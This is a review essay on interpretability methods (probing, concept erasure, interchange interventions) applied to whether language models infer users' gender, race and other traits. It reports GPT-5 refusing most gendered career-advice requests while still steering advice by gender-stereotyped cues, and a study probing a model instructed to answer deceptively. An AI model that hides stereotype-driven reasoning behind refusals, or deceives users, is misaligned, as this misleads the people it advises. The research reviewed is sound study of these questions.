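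*Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) gives an example of a probe that learned a correlated feature. The paper trained probes for race on patient data in which the only clue to race was a language or country. The probe for "White" responded strongly to Russian and Eastern European terms because Russian was the most common language among the White patients.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what a simple classifier can predict from a surface description of the input, such as the words it contains, without any access to the model. The ceiling is what the full input allows. The useful quantity is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

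U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg applied this to Chen and colleagues' probes for users' traits, the best of which reached 94–98% accuracy. A classifier that saw only short sequences of words and letters from the same conversations reached 92–98%. Language models had written those conversations while playing users with a given trait, so the trait is plain in the text. A probe can't do much better than a classifier that is already right about 95% of the time from the text alone, so Garg is right to conclude that these accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

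A probe has much more room to beat the baseline in Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A move can flip discs placed long before, so a disc's colour doesn't follow from who placed it. A baseline classifier that uses who placed each disc but ignores flips predicts 80% of squares correctly. A linear probe for "black, white or empty" does worse, at 74%, but one for "mine, theirs or empty", relative to the player about to move, gets 99% and closes 92% of the gap above the baseline. The network's activations therefore do reflect the flips, but they encode each disc by whose turn it is rather than by colour. A researcher who had tried only the colour probe would have concluded that the activations don't reflect the flips, so a low probe score is weak evidence that a network hasn't worked something out.

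### Weak and strong decodability

Another way to detect shortcuts is to test a probe on inputs unlike its training data. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan et al., 2026) distinguishes weak from strong decodability. A property is weakly decodable if the probe predicts it on new inputs from the distribution the probe was trained on. It is strongly decodable if the probe, without retraining, still predicts it after researchers change the part of the input that the property depends on. If φ is the probe, h(x) the network's representation of input x, ζ(x) the property's true value, and T the change, weak decodability requires φ(h(x)) ≈ ζ(x), and strong decodability requires φ(h(T(x))) ≈ ζ(T(x)).

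One example is a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. A linear probe trained to predict how much of a task remained reached an R² of 0.95. More flexible probes at the same layer did far better on the true labels than on shuffled ones, so the score wasn't the result of memorising. But changing the instruction from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate", with the same images, hardly changed the probe's predictions, even though an arm carrying the pear has made no progress with the apple. The probe had probably learned to estimate progress from the images alone.

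The researchers then added swapped instructions, labelled as no progress, to the training data and trained a new probe at a later layer. This probe responded to the swap, but its R² on ordinary inputs fell to 0.33. The researchers count the property as strongly decodable on this evidence, which is doubtful by their own definition because the new probe was trained on the kind of change that the test used.

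For the dancer, a strong test might change "I do ballet" to "my sister does ballet" and check that the probe's prediction moves back towards neutral. Another would add "I'm a man" and check that the prediction reverses. A probe that only detects stereotypically female words would fail both. Failing the second test wouldn't be conclusive, though, because an accurate probe would still predict "woman" if the model itself stuck to the stereotype. *Reading Between the Prompts* found models that did this despite what the user had told them.

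### Probing chatbots for the user's traits

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's experiment avoids several of these problems. They probed the open models Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2 1B. Their training data combined the 2,500 messages in which users stated their traits with 500 questions that revealed nothing about the user. They translated a quarter of the messages into ten other languages so that the probes would not depend on English wording. For each trait and layer, they trained a probe on the activations at the last token.

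The probes' AUC at the best layer was above 0.98 for gender, race and class in the three larger models, and above 0.92 in OLMo. These figures mean little by themselves, because the messages state the traits outright. The more interesting test applied the same probes, without retraining, to messages that gave only an indirect clue.

Magistral's gender probe reached an AUC of 0.989 from first names alone, and its race probe reached 0.984 from surnames alone. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared the probe's gender predictions for 50 occupations with the share of women in each, according to US labour statistics. The rank correlation was 0.866 for Qwen, 0.823 for GPT-OSS and 0.785 for Magistral. Predictions of class followed wages less closely, with correlations of 0.701 for GPT-OSS, 0.430 for Magistral and 0.396 for Qwen.

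This design answers much of Garg's criticism. Neither a word-counting classifier nor the probe can learn from "I'm a woman" and "I'm a man" that most nannies are women, so the connection between "nanny" and "woman" has to come from the model. For OLMo, the researchers could trace such connections to the training text. The probe's gender predictions for a sport correlated at 0.776 with the share of women among the people described in that text as practising it.

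The evidence is less consistent for sports than for jobs. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took pairs of items that surveyed Americans had rated differently on a masculine–feminine scale, and checked how often each model's activations put them in the same order as the respondents did. Random guessing would match the respondents' order half the time.

| Model | Jobs | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 95.7% | 87.9% |
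| Magistral 24B | 97.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85.1% | 75.8% |
| OLMo2 1B | 68.1% | 84.8% |

Magistral, the largest of the four, is barely better than guessing on sports. The survey also covered sports such as boxing and softball, but not ballet.

It is also unclear whether the probes detect the user's gender or just a gendered word. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested messages that mention other people, and the probes still identified the user's traits. But in the examples they give, the other person's trait is stated, as in "my rich neighbor". A neighbour whose trait is only implied, such as one who does ballet, would be a harder test. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report no control task, untrained network or text-only baseline. The change from stated traits to indirect clues largely makes up for this, but a comparison with the word vectors would have been useful.

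They also used steering, which shifted not only the guess between Luna and Max but also a model's guesses about whether the user's parents came from Nigeria or France and whether the user lived in the South Bronx or Manhattan. So these directions affect some outputs, but all three guesses are about the user, which is where a representation of the user is most likely to matter.

### GPT-5's career advice

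Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's main figures on career advice come from GPT-5, a model they did not probe. Across 200 pairs of jobs, GPT-5 recommended the male-stereotyped job in 82.7% of cases with a male-associated sport and in 62.5% of cases with a female-associated one. The chart's caption can also be read to mean that 62.5% is how often GPT-5 recommended the *female*-stereotyped job with a female-associated sport. The sport changed the advice on either reading, but the effect would be much larger on the second.

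GPT-5 also refused more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that it declines to reason openly from gender while "implicitly encoding and acting upon gender". Their evidence supports only part of this, because OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-5's weights and they could not examine its activations. They found the encoding in four open models and measured these refusals and recommendations in GPT-5.

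GPT-OSS is the only model that was both probed and asked for recommendations. With a female-sounding first name in its memory, it suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often as with a male-sounding one. Even so, the model may have associated the name with dance directly, without inferring the user's gender.

### Do different clues lead to the same conclusion?

If a model formed a single conclusion such as "this user is Black" and acted mainly on that, then a name, a dialect and an explicit statement should change its answers in similar ways. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice and three models, including GPT-5.2. For each request, they measured how much a clue changed the model's answer compared with its answer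 without the clue, and then correlated these changes.

Different kinds of clue for the same racial group produced changes that correlated at only about 0.66, while the same kind of clue for different groups, such as typically Black and typically White names, produced changes that correlated at about 0.98. The results for gender were similar. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that models respond to linguistic signals rather than stable demographic categories, and that tests using a single clue therefore lack construct validity, meaning they don't measure what they are supposed to. Neplenbroek and colleagues report that *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) also found differences between explicit and implicit clues.

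The 0.98 figure probably overstates the agreement between the groups. Notes with a Black-associated name and notes with a White-associated name both add a line that the original request lacked, so any effect of the extra line itself counts as agreement. Tonneau and colleagues also found that the clues changed other features of the prompt. For example, adding an earlier conversation raised the prompt's reading level by more than four school grades, and reading level had its own effect on the answers.

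They measured answers rather than activations, so their results don't contradict Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes. Several clues could move the same internal direction while each also affects the answer in other ways. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B to guess each user's race, its guess had a larger effect on the advice than the race the clue was meant to convey, which suggests that an internal conclusion contributes to the advice.

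However, that model guessed poorly. It identified 99.4% of Black users when the prompt stated their race, but only about 15% of those who wrote in African American English and at most 11.5% of those with typically Black names. It answered "White" for almost all the others. The AUC of 0.984 for race from surnames came from a different model, but a single model could produce both results, because AUC measures only ranking. A probe can rank nearly every Black-associated name above nearly every White-associated one even if the model, when asked, would answer "White" for most of the Black-associated names.

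### Topic as a stand-in for the user

A clue could also affect the answer through the conversation topic. Neplenbroek and colleagues probed Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on real conversations with people who had reported their own age, gender and other traits. In some later layers, the probes did better than guessing or always choosing the largest group, but their scores were low. Macro F1, the average across groups of a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, peaked at around 40 out of 100, and at around 70 when there were only two equally common groups to choose from.

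In their salary data, topic affected Gemma's recommendations more than demographic group did. When two users had discussed different topics, their recommended salaries differed by an average of $1,681 if they belonged to different demographic groups and $1,677 if they belonged to the same one. When they had discussed the same topic, the average differences were $1,508 and $1,483.

Topics also correlate with demographics. Younger users talk more about looking for a job, and models recommend lower salaries after such conversations. A probe for age could therefore beat guessing just by detecting talk of job hunting. Neplenbroek and colleagues' regressions analyze the advice, not the probes, so they don't show whether this happened. Training and testing a probe on conversations about a single topic would help settle the question.

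The low scores also limit what we can conclude about ordinary use from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's results. Their messages are synthetic and contain little apart from the clue, so a remark about a sport or a job stands out. In a long conversation about something else, the same remark may affect the model's activations much less.

### What decodability establishes by itself

If a probe trained only on users who stated their gender predicts "woman" for a user who mentions only ballet, the connection between ballet and gender must have come from the model. If the prediction also disappears when the dancer is the user's sister, the activations carry information about the user and not just about the word "ballet". Together, these results are good evidence that the model has computed a state representing the user as a woman. They would rule out the possibility that it suggested nursing without computing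 anything about gender.

It would not show that the state contributed to the suggestion. Wang and colleagues followed two small language models through training and measured how sensitive next-word prediction error was to changes along the directions their probes had found. For several properties, this sensitivity peaked and then declined while the probe's score rose and levelled off. A high score is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depend on a direction. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' robot, pushing the activations along the progress direction did not make the arm behave as though it were further into the task, although the probe for that direction had an R² of 0.95.

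## Causal use: whether later computation depends on the representation

A network uses a representation if removing it changes what the network computes later. In the ballet case, researchers would erase the state that represents the user as a woman, run the remaining layers, and check whether the model still suggests nursing. If the suggestion changes, and erasing something unrelated of the same size doesn't change it, the state contributed to the advice. If the model still suggests nursing, it may have linked ballet to nursing directly, without using the user's inferred gender.

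The test compares the probability that the intact network gives reply y to message x, P(y | x), with the probability after researchers remove property Z from the activations at a chosen layer, P(y | x, do(Z = 0)). The "do" indicates that researchers changed the activations directly, rather than using a message with no clue about Z.

### Which computation, and on which input

"What the network goes on to compute" can mean a later layer's output or the final reply. A middle layer might read "woman" from the state and adjust its output, and the layers after it might not use that adjustment. In that case a layer uses the state, but the reply doesn't depend on it.

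Whether the model uses a representation also depends on the input. If the dancer asks what 12 × 7 is, erasing the model's representation of her gender should leave the answer at 84, however clear that representation is. A negative result therefore applies only to the inputs and layer that researchers tested.

### How to remove a property

The standard procedure comes from Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*. It starts with an ordinary linear probe, whose weights give a direction w. If w has length 1, subtracting the activation's component along it gives

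h′ = h − (w·h)w.

In the toy network, subtracting 4.4 times the gender direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) from the activation (2, −1, 4) leaves (−0.64, −1, 0.48), which scores exactly 0. A new probe may still detect gender from some other combination of the numbers. The researchers therefore train another probe on the cleaned activations, project out its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common answer. This loop is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The researchers then put the cleaned activations back into the network.

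Any large change to the activations can hurt a model's performance, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. They then gave the erased labels back to the model as extra numbers and retrained its final step. If performance recovers, the missing property can account for the damage.

"Amnesic Probing" tested how well BERT, a language model from 2018, predicts words after information is erased from its representations. When BERT could see the word it had to predict, it was right 94.1% of the time. Erasing information about detailed parts of speech cut this to 12.3%, while erasing random directions cut it to 56.5%. A probe could identify whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet erasing that information left word prediction at 94%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy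 had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, although six points are too few to establish much.

The erasure took place just before BERT's last step, so the result shows only that this step doesn't use phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have processed them. The result also depended on the input. When BERT had to predict a hidden word from its context, erasing information about where phrases begin lowered its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and erasing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. Both drops were larger than those from random removal.

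### Removing too much and too little

INLP can destroy much more information than it targets. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the part-of-speech experiment with INLP and two newer methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activation and the average of the rest. LEACE uses a formula that provably removes all linear information about the property.

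| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after removing part of speech | Accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.1% | – |
| INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

BERT represents each word with 768 numbers, so removing 765 random directions leaves almost nothing. In this rerun, INLP did less harm than random removal, so it provided no evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. The newer methods do provide such evidence, because removing as many random directions as they do is nearly harmless.

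All three methods are linear, and a more flexible probe can often still recover the property afterwards. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that even several non-linear methods left gender partly recoverable. They built one that hides gender better but loses some other information. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced that loss. On BERT's representations of short biographies, their method lowered a classifier's accuracy on gender to about 56%, roughly chance, while another classifier could still identify the person's profession 74% of the time. At the same level of erasure, accuracy on profession was 56–61% with Akbari and colleagues' method.

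More thorough erasure isn't always a better test of use, however, because the aim is to remove the model's conclusion and leave the evidence for it in place. Simai and colleagues' guarantees assume that gender is statistically independent of everything worth keeping, and they acknowledge that otherwise nobody can fully erase gender and fully preserve the rest. Ballet is evidence of gender, so an erasure that removed everything predictive of gender would also remove the ballet. If the model then stopped suggesting nursing, the reason might be that the erasure had removed the information about ballet.

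Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, point out that the test concerns whether a model already uses a property, not whether researchers could fine-tune it to use the property after a removal. They propose checking each removal with separately trained probes. In "the boy with the keys … the door", a good removal erases the fact that the subject is singular but not the fact that "keys" is plural. For a property with k possible values, they define completeness as

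c = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · δ,

where δ is the distance between the probe's prediction after the removal and an even split. If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 70%, δ is 0.2 and completeness is 0.6. They call the preservation of other properties selectivity, which is not what Hewitt and Liang meant by the word, and combine the two scores in a harmonic mean so that doing nothing scores close to zero. In BERT, no method was reliable at every layer, and removing a value was much less reliable than swapping in a different one.

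Projection can also shift a representation towards one gender instead of removing the gender information. Suppose women average 5 along the toy network's gender direction and men average 1. Projecting the direction out sets everyone to 0, which is further towards "man" than the average man. This would not make the dancer's gender unknown, and the shift towards "man" might by itself change the advice. Setting her to 3, halfway between the averages, would be closer to a real removal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats setting a direction to zero and setting it to its average as different doses of an intervention.

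### Readable early, used late

Three studies from 2026 report that the information probes can detect in a language model can differ from the information that drives its behaviour, though the findings of all three are less clear-cut than their titles.

In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) studied how a model represents its conversation partner's expertise. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 80 layers, play both sides of 28 conversations about planning research. The characters ranged over four levels, from high-school student to professor, and never stated their credentials. At layer 8, a probe identified the partner's level with 79% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing and 32% for a classifier that saw only surface features such as hedging and sentence length. By layer 40, the probe's accuracy was close to chance.

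Okamoto and Sarti then took pairs of conversations that differed in one participant's level and added the difference between their activations to one of them, at one layer at a time. They measured how far this moved a probe at the last layer:

E = (p_patched − p_target) / (p_source − p_target).

Here p is the probe's confidence in the source's level, where the source is the conversation that supplied the difference and the target is the one that received it. E is 0 if the change has no effect and 1 if it carries through fully. E was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40 onwards. Okamoto and Sarti conclude that the representation has no causal effect where it is easiest to read and starts to have one only around the middle of the network.

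Both halves of that conclusion need qualifying. The outcome was measured with a probe rather than from the model's reply, and probes for the partner's expertise do little better than chance in the late layers. The residual stream also carries forward whatever researchers add to it, so a late addition has few layers left in which to fade. Late changes did replace about a third of the five most likely next tokens, but the overall shift in next-token probabilities was tiny. After the change at layer 8, later layers may have recomputed the partner's expertise from the partner's messages, which were still in the conversation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that changing the state at layer 8 is not enough to change what comes later, but weaker evidence that no computation uses it there.

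A test can also miss an inference because it is applied too early in the text. Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, gave a small Japanese model scenarios that left out the subject of a sentence. A linear probe at the end of the prompt could not identify the intended subject, yet the model's preferred continuation changed with the scenario 77% of the time. Braun infers that the model works out the subject while it writes. If so, there would be no representation of the subject to erase at the end of the prompt.

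### The features behind a truth probe

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, to answer deceptively and asked it whether factual statements were true or false. They started from a probe that separates true statements from false ones in the model's activations. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation into a sum of simpler features. They ranked 16,384 features by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in the feature.

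Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Removing these shared features flipped 13–27% of the model's answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features mainly affected the probe's score, which changed nearly five times as much as when the shared features were removed.

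Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect behaviour. But the probe's weights alone don't identify the responsible features, because a feature can point the same way as the probe and rarely be active. When Tiwari and colleagues also accounted for how strongly each feature was active, 16 features were enough to flip 17.6% of answers.

The flips also went almost entirely one way. In one run of 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Removal pushed the model towards "False", much as projection would push the dancer towards "man". It did not make the model more honest, or neutrally worse at telling true statements from false ones.

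### Knowing what the user wants

In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) studied messages in which users share something they have made and want either praise or criticism. When users said which they wanted, a probe identified the intention perfectly in all six models tested, even with wording it had not seen in training. In a harder version, users only implied what they wanted, for example by saying the work was a birthday present for their mother (praise) or a piece for a portfolio (criticism). Probes then scored 87–95%, compared with 65% for a classifier that only counted words.

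When users wanted praise, three of the six models withheld unwanted feedback only 57–65% of the time, whereas the other three did so 82–93% of the time. Kwon showed this failure mainly for intentions that users had stated. It was weaker and varied more between models when the intentions were unstated, so the study does not show that models commonly infer an unstated wish and then disregard it.

A model that often fails to act on the user's intention may still use its representation of that intention, because a general habit of offering tips can outweigh it. The models gave feedback on 63–80% of messages that asked for criticism. For users who wanted praise, the implied rate in the three weaker models was much lower, at about 35–43%. The models' behaviour therefore responded to the intention, though they may have been relying on the user's words and not on the state that the probe found.

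Kwon tested causal use by steering the three models. Adding a direction for "wants praise" raised their success rates to 85–98%. This shows that the direction can affect the models' behavior when researchers amplify it, but only removing it would show whether the models rely on it by default.

### Copies and backups

A removal test can miss a state that the network uses. Suppose a network stores "woman" in two places, a and b, and recommends nursing if either is active. Erasing only one changes nothing, because the other remains, so the test counts neither copy as used even though the recommendation depends on the pair. Researchers can avoid this error by erasing b first and then testing whether erasing a changes the recommendation. INLP checks for further copies within a layer, but not in other layers or at other tokens.

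Convincing examples of duplicates are hard to find. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models trained on images as well as text. In one of them, Emu3, removing a direction from either the early or the late layers hurt the same tasks to a very similar degree. They suggest that the model holds redundant copies. But if the copies were fully redundant, removing one should have done no harm, so the result fits two necessary stages of one process at least as well.

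Later layers may also make up for a removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, and found that another attention layer compensated. Elazar and colleagues found that later layers could recover the erased information itself. After they removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6–13 points less accurate than usual, compared with 17–46 points when they removed it from the second half of the network.

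Unlike a duplicate, a backup does nothing until the original fails. If erasing "woman" causes a later layer to infer the user's gender again from "ballet", the model still used the erased state in the ordinary run. Researchers can check for such compensation by probing later layers after the erasure and, if the property has returned, erasing it there too. Compensation is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it in many later layers of several models but describes it as imperfect and noisy. Compensation is therefore more likely to reduce a state's measured effect than to hide it entirely.

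Some apparent repair may occur without a backup. Models contain components that suppress the upcoming answer, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* notes a well-studied case in which this suppression weakens when researchers remove the components that supply the answer. The output then changes less than expected, even though no other part of the network has recovered the missing information.

### Removals that damage other functions

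The opposite error is to count a state as used because removing it broke something else. Zhang and colleagues' main experiment has some of the best controls against this. They removed the direction that separates text from images in Chameleon-7B while the model worked on text-only problems. Accuracy fell by 27.6 points on following a route through an imagined space but rose by 5.6 points on true-or-false logic. Removing random directions might do less harm simply because activations vary little along them, so the researchers also removed other directions that carried as much of the activations' total magnitude. Removing those did not hurt spatial problems more than logic.

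The same kind of removal was much less selective in BAGEL, which has separate pathways for interpreting images and generating them. Removing the direction from the generation pathway lowered accuracy much more on spatial problems than on logic problems, but it also lowered accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 53.6 points. In the pathway for interpreting images, a probe read the corresponding direction with 73% accuracy, yet removing it had no selective effect. Removing 16 directions there lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on spatial problems and 32.3 on the comparison tasks. Testing only spatial problems would have wrongly suggested that those 16 directions serve spatial reasoning in particular.

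In the dancer example, the equivalent precaution is to check that the model can still identify her as a ballet dancer, describe what nurses do, and give sensible advice when the user's gender is irrelevant to the question.

### Whether an unused conclusion was still drawn

If the removal is clean, no backup takes over, and the model still suggests nursing, the model could still have inferred that the user is a woman. To infer something is to arrive at it from evidence, whether or not the conclusion is used afterwards. Siegel's customer has concluded that the post-office clerk is kind even if she then just buys her stamps and leaves. Similarly, Balcells and colleagues found that language models' activations supported better predictions about a hidden process than the models made.

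This reply is good when the question didn't call for the conclusion. A model that has worked out the dancer's gender has still done so if it answers "84". The reply is much weaker if the network never uses the state on any input. The customer could act on her conclusion or mention it if it came up. If nothing in a network would ever respond to the "woman" state, only the researchers' probe connects that state with gender. A probe could also read Hewitt and Liang's untrained layer, which hadn't learned anything from which to draw a conclusion.

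The most defensible requirement is therefore that the network use the representation on some input, not necessarily the one in question. Suppose a model suggests nursing as a career for a ballet dancer. If erasing its representation of "woman" changes its guess at the dancer's first name but not its career advice, the model inferred her gender but suggested nursing for some other reason. It may still use the inference later in the conversation, because the activations it computed at the word "ballet" remain available when it writes its next reply.

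## Counterfactual intervention: changing the inferred value and watching the output

Removing a state can show that a network depends on it, but not what the state represents. If erasing a state thought to represent "woman" stops a chatbot from suggesting nursing, it might have represented the user's gender, her interest in dance or just a leaning towards certain jobs.

Replacing the state with a specific alternative is a stricter test, because it should produce a particular output. If a state stands for "Texas", changing it to "California" should make the model answer "Sacramento" when asked for the capital and "Los Angeles" when asked for the largest city. In the ballet case, changing "woman" to "man" should make the model give the advice it would give a man who does ballet. It should also change the model's guess at the user's first name, but not its answer about the user's hobby.

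### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". To find out whether it had inferred "Texas" on the way, the researchers built a replacement model that approximates Haiku's computation with 30 million features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced which features contributed to the answer and grouped them by meaning under labels such as "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

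They then tested these groups in Haiku itself. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

The researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still named Dallas, so the California features must have determined the answer.

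The swap doesn't show how much the "Texas" state normally contributes. Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin that operates alongside the two-step one. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention, particularly when the inserted place wasn't a US state. These are also selected successes, since the researchers say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

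The swap also tested only one kind of question, and an internal state that meant "the capital is Sacramento" would have produced the same answer as one that meant "California". Testing a single question can mislead us about what an internal state does. In Anthropic's experiment with the Spanish passage, a swap changed the language that Claude named but not the language it wrote in.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

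In an earlier experiment, Li and colleagues tested many consequences of a single change. They trained Othello-GPT in 2022 and used probes that identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. But *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) points out that a sophisticated probe could itself have computed the board from the list of moves, even if Othello-GPT didn't represent it.

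Li and colleagues edited the model's activations to represent a different board. Its predicted moves changed to ones that were legal on the edited board, although the list of moves in its input was the same.

In Othello, a player may place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs against one of the player's own. If it is black's turn and a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order, black can play on the empty square. If an edit turns the white disc black, this row no longer permits that move, and moves elsewhere may become legal or illegal too. We can therefore predict a whole set of legal moves from each edit, and a state that only made one particular move more likely would fail the test.

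Othello's rules determine exactly what should follow from an edit. Career advice has no such rules, so the best available standard is the advice the model itself gives a user who says that he is a man and does ballet.

### Scoring a series of swaps

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a theory called causal abstraction to make this test precise. Researchers start with an algorithm that the network might implement. In the Dallas case, the algorithm finds the state S that contains the city and then looks up the requested fact about S. The researchers also need an alignment, which specifies the part Z of the network's activations that is supposed to carry S.

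An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researchers run the network on the source and record Z. They then run it on the base but replace Z with the recorded value. They make the same swap in the algorithm, which tells them what output to expect. If the network and the algorithm agree after every possible intervention, the algorithm is an exact simplification of the network. Real networks rarely meet that standard, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of input pairs on which the two agree:

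IIA = (number of pairs where N(b, Z ← Z(s)) = A(b, S ← S(s))) / (number of pairs).

Here N is the network's output, A is the algorithm's, b is the base and s is the source. The arrow means "replaced by". Suppose researchers test five pairs and get these results:

| Base question | Source question | Algorithm after swap | Network after swap | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, Dallas | Capital, Oakland | Sacramento | Sacramento | Yes |
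| Capital, Oakland | Capital, Houston | Austin | Austin | Yes |
| Capital, Dallas | Capital, Houston | Austin | Austin | Yes |
| Capital, Dallas | Largest city, Miami | Tallahassee | Tallahassee | Yes |
| Largest city, Dallas | Capital, Oakland | Los Angeles | Houston | No |

The IIA is 4/5, or 80%. A swap that did nothing would still score 20%, because Dallas and Houston are in the same state, so swapping them doesn't change the algorithm's output. The Miami pair tests whether the swap just copies the source's answer, which would have been Jacksonville. In the last pair, the network may have used a stored link between Dallas and Houston instead of the state. If the researchers had asked only for capitals, the IIA would have been 100%. The score therefore applies only to a particular algorithm, alignment and set of questions.

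### Finding where the variable is

A variable may not correspond to any single unit. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that should answer "true" only if its inputs x1 and x2 are both 1. Its hidden units are h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2 and h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2, and it answers "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8. The proposed algorithm stores the two inputs separately and then combines them.

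With the base input (0, 1) and the source input (1, 1), swapping the stored value of x1 should turn the answer from "false" to "true". But replacing h1 with its value from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is still "false". The swap fails because each hidden unit mixes both inputs. Rotating the pair (h1, h2) by 20 degrees makes its two coordinates exactly x1 and x2. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating back then gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, which is "true".

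The right rotation isn't known in advance for a large network, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. For each pair of inputs, the method rotates both activations, copies a fixed number of coordinates from the source to the base, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's, leaving the network's weights unchanged. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to copy.

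When the variable occupies a single direction v of length 1, the swap is

h′ = h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v.

In the toy network with the gender direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), the dancer's activation (2, −1, 4) scores 4.4. If a male wrestler's activation scores 1, swapping in that score gives (2, −1, 4) − 3.4·(0.6, 0, 0.8) = (−0.04, −1, 1.28), which also scores 1. A real input determines the size of the change, whereas in steering the researchers choose it.

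Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and answers "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For an algorithm that first compares the objects within each pair, DAS reached an IIA of up to 100% in the first layer. The best result from searching through groups of individual neurons was 60%. An algorithm that only stores the first object scored between 49% and 55%, about the same as guessing. These scores come from the data used to learn the rotation, so they don't measure how well it works on new inputs.

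### Did the swap change the conclusion or the evidence?

A second experiment by Geiger and colleagues shows how a swap can succeed without changing a conclusion. They used a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a state that seemed to represent whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 100%. But a further search split that state into separate representations of the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%. BERT was apparently representing the two words at that point, and a later step could work out the relation. In the object-matching network, a similar attempt to split the state for "these two match" did no better than guessing.

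The ballet case has the same problem, because replacing "ballet" with "wrestling" inside the model could change the career advice just as replacing "woman" with "man" would. As with removal, researchers should check that after they replace "woman" with "man", the model's output still identifies the user as doing ballet.

### Alignments that do the computation themselves

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the alignment to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under a few further assumptions. The main ones are that each layer's activations differ for every input and that some activation at each layer can produce each output. An unrestricted alignment can then identify the exact input from the activations,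 look up what the algorithm would have stored, and map the result to an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, so researchers attribute to the network a computation that the alignment performs.

A network can get a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) without being able to do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like "Ann and Bob met, and Bob gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Ann". Untrained language models reached an IIA of 100% with a flexible non-linear alignment. IIA followed the models' ability much more closely when the alignment was linear.

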